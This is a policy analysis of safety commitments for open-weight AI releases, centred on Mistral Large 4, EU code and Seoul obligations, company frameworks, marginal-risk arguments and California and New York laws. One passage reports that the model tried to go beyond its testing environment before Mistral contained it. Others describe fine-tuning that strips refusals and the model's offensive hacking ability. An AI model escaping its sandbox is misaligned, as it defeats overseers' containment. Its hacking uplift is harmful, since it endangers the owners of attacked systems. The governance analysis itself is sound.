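Mistral, the Paris company behind Europe's most capable open-weight models, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although lists of companies with a safety framework leave it out. It promised to withhold models whose risks exceed its thresholds, but it doesn't seem to have published any. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which contains a more precise rule for the most advanced models. In October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4 and acknowledged in the same announcement that the model could help people carry out real cyberattacks.

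### No published thresholds

Mistral was due to publish a framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) did not list one in December 2025, Zhu found none in September 2026, and searches on 4 December 2026 also found none. The aggregator Longterm Wiki says that a framework exists, but nothing else confirms this.

Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. Under the EU code, a company gives its framework to the European Commission's AI Office and has to publish a summary only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A confidential framework might therefore satisfy the code, but it would not meet the Seoul commitments, in which Mistral promised to publish.

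Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek received the only failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Mistral had the lowest score. The index covers governance and transparency as well as risk, so the grade does not measure how dangerous Mistral's models are.

### Who the EU code covers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can voluntarily use to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters are open to all these developers. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. In a statement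 on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

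The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha among the signatories, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta's models in the EU, but Meta has to show compliance another way.

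### How a signatory decides

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains all the parts of a conditional commitment.

| Part of a commitment | In the EU code |
|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | The company cannot determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, or foresees that they soon won't be |
| Baseline of comparison | None for the main decision; some duties are lighter for models similar to one already assessed |
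| Mitigation test | Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model |
| Consequence | Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess it again |
| Decision-maker | The company, which reports its reasoning to the AI Office |
| Exceptions | None that lets a company proceed while it considers the risk unacceptable |

A signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it must define measurable tiers of increasing risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company then explains which results it would accept, and why. When it compares a model with these tiers, it adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or the model becomes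 more dangerous after release.

For example, a company might define its highest tier for cyber offence as the ability to break into an ordinary business network without human help. It could decide that a model at that tier is acceptable only if safeguards prevent criminals from using that ability. If the model didn't meet that condition, the company would have to withhold it until new safeguards were in place and a new assessment showed that the risk was acceptable.

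Each company sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments. But it must justify its tiers to a regulator in a framework completed at least two weeks before a model goes on the market.

### Open weights under the code

The code has no separate threshold for open weights, but it covers their release more clearly than the Seoul text does. The AI Act lists direct download as one way of putting a model on the market, so a developer could not argue that only the people who run the model are deploying it.

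The requirement for robust mitigations is the hardest part for an open-weight developer to meet. Under the chapter, safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, and companies are to take their release strategy into account. The company in the example above might therefore be able to offer its model through a service that checks customers and blocks attacks, but not to publish the weights.

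The chapter lists staged access, such as keeping the weights private at first, as a possible mitigation. This is sensible because two of the code's remedies, withdrawal and recall, have little effect once people have copied the weights.

Under the security rules, a signatory must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them, and need not protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. The second exemption covers more models as more capable ones are openly released. It applies only to protection against theft and does not make a model's misuse risks acceptable. Google's framework makes a similar distinction.

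### Why the open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the Act's requirements to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption makes sense because anyone can inspect an open model directly.

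The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, because being able to inspect a model doesn't stop someone from using it to make a weapon. According to the Act's preamble, measures to ensure compliance may also be harder to implement after an open release. Developers of these models therefore have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its systemic risks whatever licence they choose.

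Mistral Large 4 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption in any case. Its licence allows modification and commercial use, but businesses need separate permission from Mistral to sell access to the model as a service. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that this is not a classic open-source licence and that Mistral's documents do not give the model's classification under the Act.

Mistral classes its earlier flagship, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. Outsiders can't easily check such a label. The *Mistral Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores how much AI companies disclose, found no information about the computation used to train another model, Mistral Medium 3.

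For Large 4, the hardware allows a rough estimate. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, a typical share, the time needed to reach the Act's line would be

10^25 / (3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.6 million seconds

or about a month. Developers often train their largest models for longer than that, so Large 4 may well be over the line. It would have to process about 34 trillion tokens to get there, which is a lot but within the range of recent models. If Large 4 is over the line, Mistral has to apply the code's rule on acceptable risk. If it isn't, the Seoul commitments are the only known promise that could have led Mistral to withhold it.

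### Mistral Large 4 before the weights came out

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, through its API on 6 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 50 billion of them for each token. Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026). Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* gave the date as 27 October. According to news.at, the weights appeared on 29 October, two days later than Cybernews had reported but within Mistral's deadline.

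The wait had a safety purpose. Mistral wrote that until the release it was "red-teaming" the model, or deliberately attacking it, together with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. These testers received a version with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. That was a good choice because attackers would be able to remove the released model's restrictions.

Mistral continued reinforcement learning on the model throughout the same weeks and reported "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult command-line work, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. The testers who began in early October therefore worked with a weaker model than the one Mistral published. Mistral does not say whether they repeated their tests on the final version.

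Mistral also did not name any finding that would have made it postpone or cancel the release. Like Z.ai with GLM-5.3, it announced the length of the delay before the testing was complete.

### What Mistral tested

The results that Mistral published are mainly about hacking and resistance to misuse.

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known software flaw and then patching it | Preview | 82%, the highest of any model |
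| Cybench, 40 exercises from security competitions | Preview | 93% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, on finding, reproducing and patching flaws | Released weights | 51% |
| Refusing malicious cyber requests | Released weights | 96.6% on average |
| B3, attacks that try to take over or extract information from an AI agent | Released weights | Resisted 97.1%, up from 93.3% in the preview |

The first result reflects willingness to do the task as well as skill. Mistral notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on that test because they refuse the task. It presents Large 4's compliance as an advantage, since defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. The argument is fair, but attackers also need to prove that a flaw is real.

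On Cybench, Large 4 did about as well as Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta could no longer rule out a high risk rating in cybersecurity. The similar scores suggest that Large 4 needed the harder tests of complete attacks on networks, on which Muse Spark 1.1 did badly. Mistral's announcements include no results from such tests. The Cybench scores don't establish that Large 4 is high-risk, because the two companies may have run the test differently.

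They also report nothing on biological or chemical weapons, and no results from adversarial fine-tuning. The refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral published it, but customers already adapt Large 4 with their own security data. A technical report was due after the weights and could fill some of these gaps, but too late to affect the release.

One hint about loss of control came from Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, who told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, as Cybernews reported. He said the company had expected and prevented this. Mistral could contain the model on its own machines, but people who download it will have to set up their own controls.

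### An acknowledged danger

During the preview, Mistral monitored how people used Large 4 for cybersecurity and saw the model refuse to attack live targets that it had no inside information about. But in the announcement of the weights, Mistral wrote that "we see a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks". It said it was modifying the model's guardrails in response and would continue to update them in the following months.

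This is how staged access should work, with a company monitoring a model on its own service and finding a danger before the release becomes permanent. But adding guardrails to Mistral's API works much better for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the guardrails don't reach the copies that people have downloaded. Waiting until the guardrails were finished would have helped a little, though not against an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

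Whether Mistral broke its Seoul promise depends on thresholds that nobody outside the company has seen. A "potential for uplift" could be a small risk that a company might reasonably tolerate, or the kind of severe risk that the signatories promised to keep below a limit. Mistral had the evidence to determine which it was but has not published it.

Mistral could defend releasing Large 4 by pointing to competing models, since withholding it might have denied attackers very little. GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking skills, had been available for download since August, and Mistral itself was selling access to it. Mistral claimed a wide lead on the Cyber Index only over open models from outside China, which suggests that the best Chinese models were close or ahead. However, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at the launch that the model was above its Chinese rivals in some respects,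 "including cyber", and the defence is weaker if he was right.

Mistral limits one variant, specialised for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), to Orange Cyberdefense and other selected partners. It vets these partners and restricts them by contract to systems they own or have authority to test. This shows that Mistral will limit access to a model because of what it can do, but it has not stated what level of ability would lead it to do so. A skilled group could also train the public weights towards the same specialism.

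### Apertus, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs

Other European developers publish weights too, but their language models are much further from the frontier. Apertus is a fully open project of two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger of its first two models, published in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

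6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

This is a little under two-thirds of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A successor twice the size, trained on the same data, would exceed that amount. The project has focused mainly on openness and lawful training data, and it does not seem to have stated a risk threshold above which it would withhold a model.

Aleph Alpha has signed the EU code, but this commits it to little on withholding weights. Its open Pharia models from 2024 have about seven billion parameters and are far below the Act's threshold, so the safety chapter does not apply to them.

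Black Forest Labs, a German company, makes the FLUX image generators. Thresholds for biological weapons or hacking matter little for these models, whose main severe risk is abusive sexual imagery. In the model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, the company says that outside testers tried to produce such images and that it approved the release based on the findings. This is closer to a release condition than anything known from Apertus or Aleph Alpha, though the company did not publish in advance the standard the model had to meet.

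## One model judged under each commitment

The commitments are easiest to compare on a single case. The model described here is fictional, and so are its test results.

> A company plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model. Overall, the model is about as capable as the best existing models, including the company's own. Without extra training, it solves 82 per cent of the challenges in one category of simple hacking tasks within ten attempts each. It refuses 95 per cent of hazardous biology requests. The company then fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would. The copy refuses almost none of these requests and matches human experts on biology tests, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

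Suppose each developer in turn had built this model. The Seoul commitments and Google's framework would apply because the model is at the frontier. Meta's February 2025 framework would apply under the wider of its two definitions, but under the narrower one, adopted a month later, Meta could have published the model without applying its rule. The 2026 results below use Meta's April text, although Meta has cited a framework with a newer name since October.

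### The hacking score

Only Meta's 2026 framework sets a definite consequence for a score of 82 per cent. This exceeds the framework's 75 per cent trigger, so Meta would provisionally rate the model high-risk and delay the release until it had run harder tests. Because the model exceeded the trigger without extra training, Meta would have to delay a closed launch too.

If the model then failed to complete a realistic attack on a network or to exploit a critical flaw in popular software, Meta would probably lower the hacking rating to moderate. If it succeeded, Meta would have to study how much the ability helps attackers compared with defenders, and consider giving special access to defenders such as the makers of widely used software.

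The score would do little to show whether the model crosses the thresholds in the other commitments. In 2025, Meta defined the relevant ability as reliable success on complex challenges "at the level of a professional cyber expert", which simple challenges cannot show. OpenAI's High level concerns large-scale attacks, and the company relied on professional-level challenges and simulated networks to assess gpt-oss. Google has published no test score for its cyber level. A signatory of the Seoul commitments would compare the score with whatever threshold it had chosen.

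With a fixed trigger, luck could decide whether a model near the line gets the harder tests, because a single challenge in a category of 20 can move the score by five points. But outsiders can at least see from the score that Meta owes them a second set of results.

### The biology result

The decision on biology depends on which copy the company judges. The model as shipped gives a hazardous answer to about 5 requests in 100, while the fine-tuned copy answers nearly all of them with expert knowledge.

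Meta's 2026 rules suggest that it would judge the model by the fine-tuned copy, comparing the copy's results with expert performance where possible. This model would probably be high-risk, so Meta could deploy it outside the company only with "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack. The 95 per cent refusal rate would not be enough, because the refusals disappear under continued training. Meta would have to keep the weights private, but it could still sell access to the model if its filters worked and the hacking tests went well.

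OpenAI would probably reach the same result. Its fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High largely because it was poor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The fictional model doesn't have that weakness, so the Safety Advisory Group would find it hard to rate it below High. OpenAI would then need safeguards that still work after people download the model, and it has none that clearly do. The chief executive could still accept the residual risk.

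The result under Meta's 2025 text is less certain. The model has the graduate-level knowledge and doctoral proficiency that Meta listed for its novice scenario, so Meta would have run further tests to see whether it gave significant uplift. But Meta promised only to account for tools and software that an attacker might add. It could have judged the shipped version, counted the refusals as a mitigation and rated the model moderate. That would have been a poor reading, because Meta also committed to assessing whether risks would stay within its thresholds under the planned form of release.

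Google would probably find that the model had reached the critical capability level for biological weapons. It would then have to explain in its safety case why the risk was acceptable even though fine-tuning removes almost every refusal. That would be hard to argue, but Google has not defined "acceptable" or committed to testing a fine-tuned copy of a Gemma model.

The Seoul commitments require companies to assess foreseeable misuse and to give specific examples of situations with intolerable risk. If a signatory had listed a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, outsiders could compare this model with that example. They can't make such a comparison for a signatory that never published a framework.

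| Rule | Trigger | Mitigation test | Consequence | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A breach of the company's own threshold; no rule on modified models | The company judges whether residual risk stays below the threshold | Withhold if the company counts the fine-tuned copy; otherwise it may publish | Whoever the company appoints |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift in biology; no score for hacking | Risk must fall to moderate; no rule on attackers who fine-tune | Withhold until mitigated | An unnamed leadership team |
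| Meta, April 2026 | 82% on simple hacking challenges; expert-level biology after fine-tuning | Safeguards must withstand continued training | Hold for harder hacking tests; withhold the weights because of biology | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI | Probably High in biology; hacking unclear until harder tests | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; no figure | Withhold, by inference from general rules | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
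| Google | Probably the critical level for biological weapons; no test score | Residual risk must be "acceptable"; no definition | Withhold, by inference from the deployment condition | An unnamed governance function |
| No pledge | None | None | None | The developer |

A developer with no pledge could publish the model at once and break no promise. It could also be careful by choice.

None of these texts specifies how much effort a company must put into its simulated attack. A company that fine-tuned the copy for a day could therefore rate the model lower than one that did so for a month, and both would have followed their rules.

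### After a rival publishes an equal model

Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model with the same test results a week before the company's planned release. The company's model is as dangerous as before, but an attacker who wants those abilities can already get them by downloading the rival's model.

| Rule | What the rival's release changes | Likely result for the weights |
|---|---|---|
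| Seoul commitments | Nothing, unless the company's own threshold refers to existing tools | Depends on the company's threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Raises the baseline for uplift and makes the critical level almost unreachable | Published |
| Meta, April 2026 | The list of catastrophic outcomes stays the same, but an uplift study might find little gain | Withheld, on the better reading |
| OpenAI | Lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if it meets several conditions | Withheld, unless it finds safeguards better than the rival's |
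| Google | The critical level stays the same, but "acceptable" can take the rival's model into account | No clear answer |
| No pledge | Nothing | The developer's choice |

Something like this may already have happened. Meta introduced Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which does not rule out a Chinese model that is as good or better.

### What each company wrote about its rivals

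The Seoul commitments have no clause on other developers' releases, but a company may base its threshold on "other relevant risk factors" and could use that phrase to take existing models into account. A model can also fall out of scope when a rival releases a better one, but not when the rival's model only matches it.

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. In its April 2025 framework, it wrote that another developer might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk in the world whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it has to:

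- confirm rigorously that the release has happened
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change in public
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim

The last condition is difficult to meet with open weights. The rival has published a model whose refusals anyone can remove. If OpenAI did the same, its safeguards would at best equal the rival's, which would not meet the condition. OpenAI could meet it by offering the model only as a service, giving the weights only to vetted organisations, or filtering the training data so thoroughly that restoring the missing knowledge would take serious effort. The clause is therefore less of a loophole for open weights than it looks, provided OpenAI follows all of it.

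Google's remarks are shorter and looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that some mitigations do much less good unless the whole industry applies them, and it recommended these to the industry as a whole. It added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

That could describe almost any situation, because some developer will always be doing less. Google did not promise to announce that it was relaxing a protocol, or to keep doing more than the developer it was responding to. The reasoning also applies better to some measures than to others. Protecting weights from thieves achieves little if the thieves can download an equally capable model, but monitoring a hosted model still prevents misuse of that model.

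Google's thresholds partly make up for this. Google measures harm against a world without generative AI, so the rival's model would not move the fictional model back below the critical level. Google would have to admit the model was dangerous and then argue for publishing it anyway.

### Meta's change of baseline

Meta has no separate clause on rivals. Instead, it deals with them through its baselines, which it changed in 2026.

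Both versions of Meta's framework list only "net new" catastrophic outcomes. In 2025, Meta judged whether an outcome was new by comparison with "existing tools and resources". Meta also wrote that it might remove an outcome that no longer met its criteria. Once the rival's model was available, Meta could have argued that novices already had the means to make a known weapon, so the outcome was no longer net new. If Meta had removed the outcome, the fictional model could not have exceeded a threshold for it.

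The wording allowed this, though Meta probably never intended it. Meta would have had to revise its framework and admit that a catastrophe was already within reach, which would be an odd reason to relax. The rival's release would also have made a critical or high rating less likely, since Meta's tests for both levels depended on what other models could do. It could even have affected Meta's choice of safeguards, which took account of "the mitigations that have been applied to existing models in the same class". If the rival had relied on refusals, Meta could have treated refusals as a normal safeguard.

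In 2026 Meta added to its definition that the outcome must be impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release can no longer remove an outcome from the list. Meta also dropped the phrase "this particular model" from its test for the critical level. It no longer names competitors' mitigations among the factors that inform its own, but it still uses comparable models to work out which safeguards might apply.

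The hacking scenarios changed in the same direction. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an AI-assisted attack with the price of similar services on the black market. It now compares the cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This wording is flawed because Meta's glossary defines frontier AI as a model that Meta is developing. Read literally, the comparison excludes only Meta's models. Meta more likely meant frontier AI in general, since the literal reading would contradict its new definition of "net new".

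The 2026 glossary keeps one part of the old baseline. The comparison group in an uplift study still has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Suppose, hypothetically, that novices complete 10 per cent of a set of planning tasks with the internet alone, 40 per cent with the rival's model and 41 per cent with Meta's. The uplift is 31 percentage points against the internet but only one against the rival's model. Meta could use the same experiment to call its model either dangerous or harmless, depending on which comparison it chose.

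The rest of the 2026 text supports the larger figure. A model that guides a group through making a weapon is "a material factor" in that attack even if the group could have picked a different model, and that is enough for a high rating. Uplift studies are also only one of several tests Meta may use.

The high rating in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* fits this reading, since an open model had done about as well. Meta could remove the remaining doubt by adding a second comparison group with no AI model to its uplift studies and publishing both comparisons.

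### The case for judging marginal risk

The best-known argument for comparing a release with what people already have is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They argue that it isn't enough to show that someone could misuse an open model, because people can misuse search engines and textbooks too. What matters is how much risk open models add to closed models and older technology. Their method has six steps, which can be applied to the fictional model:

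1. **Identify the threat.** A small group without specialist training tries to make a known pathogen.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** The group already has the internet and closed models that refuse most such requests.
3. **Consider existing defences.** Companies that sell synthetic DNA may screen orders, and some materials are hard to get.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** An experiment could compare groups with and without the fine-tuned copy.
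5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Better screening might catch more orders, but it wouldn't stop a group that already has the material.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Expert scores on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. They concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models, not that the risk was small. That finding dates from early 2024, when open models were much weaker.

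Their argument is strong against commitments triggered by a model's knowledge alone. If a company withheld every model that could explain how a pathogen spreads, it would lose all the benefits of publishing them and prevent very little harm, since the same explanation is in any library.

The argument gives less support to how companies have used it. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models as a group with a world that has no open models. OpenAI instead asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the frontier of existing open models, and Google compared Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 with larger open models. Under the original method, the rival's open release would not make the fictional model look safer, because the rival's model would be part of the risk under study.

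### How each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Özcan and colleagues complain of a moving target for this reason, and OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning when they tested gpt-oss.

In this invented example, a group of novices has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with a search engine. Each new open model adds 2 percentage points to that chance, and every company has promised to withhold a model that adds more than 5 points.

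| Release | Chance of success | Added to the previous release | Added to a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Tenth | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

A company that compares its model with the previous release never has to withhold anything. With a search engine as the fixed baseline, the third release would be over the limit. In general, if each model adds *d* points and the limit is *L*, a fixed baseline stops the first release for which

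*n* × *d* > *L*

where *n* is the number of releases so far, including the new one. With a moving baseline, *n* is always 1.

The objection is strong against models that each add a little risk, but it doesn't settle the case of the fictional model, which adds nothing to any test score once the rival's model is out. Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding the fictional model would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without stopping attackers, who would use the rival's.

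That reply assumes that a model with equal scores is a perfect substitute, which is unlikely. Each of the two models solves 82 per cent of the hacking challenges within ten attempts. If they failed on unrelated challenges, an attacker using both would solve

1 − (0.18 × 0.18) ≈ 0.97

or 97 per cent. If they failed on exactly the same ones, the attacker would gain nothing. The true figure would be somewhere in between. An attacker could get part of this gain by running the rival's model ten more times, but a different model is less likely to repeat the same mistakes. The new model might also be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at explaining things to a novice.

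How long the rival's model has been public also matters. After a year, software makers would have had time to fix many of the flaws that a model of this ability can find, but after a week they would have fixed few, and a second model would add to the number of people looking for the rest. A company that relies on a rival's release could reasonably wait until defenders have caught up, though none of the clauses on rivals requires this. Waiting helps less in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update.

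### Whether holding back achieves anything

Another argument concerns competition between countries. *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes an essay that Mark Zuckerberg published alongside Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presented American open models as critical to challenging those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. On this view, a rival's release is a positive reason to publish, because a company that withholds its model leaves its competitor unchallenged.

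This argument about benefits may be a good one for most models, but a company could compete without publishing a model that can help someone make a weapon. It could publish a version trained without dangerous biology data, or a somewhat weaker model.

*Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. It notes that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. This makes the choice of baseline more urgent, because the faster open models improve, the sooner a company can point to one that matches its own.

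The value of restraint also depends on how many developers can build such a model. If only two can and one holds back, people's access to the ability depends entirely on the other. If ten can, one company's decision has little effect on access, and a fixed baseline mostly makes that company lose users. However, companies' promises can change how many of them would release such a model. If several commit to withholding theirs even after a rival releases one, the least careful company is at least the only one releasing it.

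A reasonable rule would keep the two comparisons separate. The company would use a fixed baseline, such as a search engine or the tools of 2021, to decide whether a model is dangerous. It could publish a dangerous model because of a rival's release only under a written exception with conditions. OpenAI's framework comes closest to this. It improves on Meta's 2025 approach because the company has to invoke the exception publicly, so outsiders can dispute it. When the rival's model becomes part of the baseline instead, the company reports a moderate rating and never has to disclose that the same model would have been high-risk before the rival's release.

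Such an exception also determines who has to produce the evidence. The poor state of research that Kapoor and colleagues described makes it hard to prove whether a release adds risk. Under a moving baseline, a company can treat weak evidence of added risk as permission to publish. OpenAI's conditions put the burden on the company, which must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

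## Legal force and outside checks

If a company published weights in breach of its own safety framework, nobody could recover the copies already downloaded, leaving punishment as the only recourse. In the United States, California's attorney general has the clearest power to punish the company. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws let each company write the rules it must follow, and they probably don't cover several of the best-known open-weight models.

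### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law California enacted in September 2025. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law sets no threshold of its own and doesn't forbid anyone to publish a dangerous model.

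A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The cyberattack part of the definition would therefore not cover a criminal who directs a downloaded model through each step of a hack.

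The law is stricter about information that was already available. It disregards information that is public in a similar form only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company could cite a textbook in its defence but not a rival's open model.

Publishing a model's weights also plainly counts as deployment under SB 53, a question the Seoul commitments left open. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which might cover sharing weights with testers but hardly a public download.

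By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law is stricter on timing than Meta's framework, in which the company promises a preparedness report only "in a timely manner". A developer can meet the requirement by including the summaries in a model card, which it can redact to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators could later find out what it knew.

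Only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If one release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The law provides for court orders to stop retaliation against employees, but not to stop a release.

The attorney general can also seek a penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false or misleading statement could be easier to prove than a breach of a vague threshold, for example if a company said a model had passed a test that the company never ran.

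### Open-weight models below the computing threshold

By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters for each token, would cross the law's line only after training on

10^26 / (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^14

or about 400 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 330 trillion for Mistral Large 4 and 540 trillion for Gemma 4 31B. Apertus, by comparison, learned from 15 trillion. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on 40 trillion tokens, it would have reached a tenth of the line, and reinforcement learning and other later training would have had to supply the rest. These models are therefore probably not frontier models under SB 53, although none of the three developers seems to have published a figure that would settle it.

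A company with a larger closed model could still be a large frontier developer. Google, for example, has probably trained a Gemini model above the line. It is less clear whether California could penalise such a company for breaking its own rule on a smaller open model. The penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the company's "own frontier AI framework", which suggests that it could. But the law defines that framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A narrower reading, which leaves promises about smaller models voluntary, fits these definitions better.

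California's legislators wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, with input from the open-source community and others.

### Weakening the rule before a release

Suppose a company's framework requires it to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. On 1 March, tests show that its new frontier model can do this. On 2 March the company changes "withhold" to "release if the benefits outweigh the risks", and on 3 March it publishes the weights.

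SB 53 would not clearly prevent this. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, in this case by 1 April. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The attorney general could argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the company could avoid the dispute by publishing the new framework before releasing the weights.

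The company would find it harder to make the change quietly. Its summary of the test results is due by 3 March, so readers should learn about the dangerous ability when the weights are released, unless the company redacts it. The duty to justify changes also adds something to the Seoul promise, since Zhu found that companies had explained only eight of their revisions.

Meta's change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" came three months after SB 53 took effect. In the new framework, Meta promises to use its change log to record a justification for each modification, but the April 2026 entry lists the changes without giving reasons. That doesn't establish a breach of SB 53, because the law doesn't specify where the justification must appear or how detailed it must be.

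### Features that Meta's framework shares with the law

Several of Meta's 2026 additions closely resemble SB 53:

- **Computing threshold:** both use 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- **Reports by employees:** both provide for anonymous internal reports, updates to the person who made the report, and protection from retaliation. Both also refer to a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".
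- **Internal use:** Meta will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California requires such summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

Meta mentions "evolving regulatory requirements" but doesn't name SB 53 as a reason for these changes. The shared wording makes it likely that SB 53 had some influence, but Meta could also have adopted these measures because they had become common in the industry.

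California requires companies to share employee reports with their officers and directors every quarter but, as a safeguard, drops this requirement for an officer accused in the report. Meta's plan mentions no such exception for the two officers who receive its employee reports.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 no longer contains the ban. The first version would have let the state act against a dangerous release even if the company had never promised to withhold such models.

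The amendment also removed a rule that extended the act to any model distilled from a frontier model, including small open ones. Under that rule, Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, would have qualified if Muse Spark did. Under the final version, Glimmer would have to reach 10^26 operations on its own.

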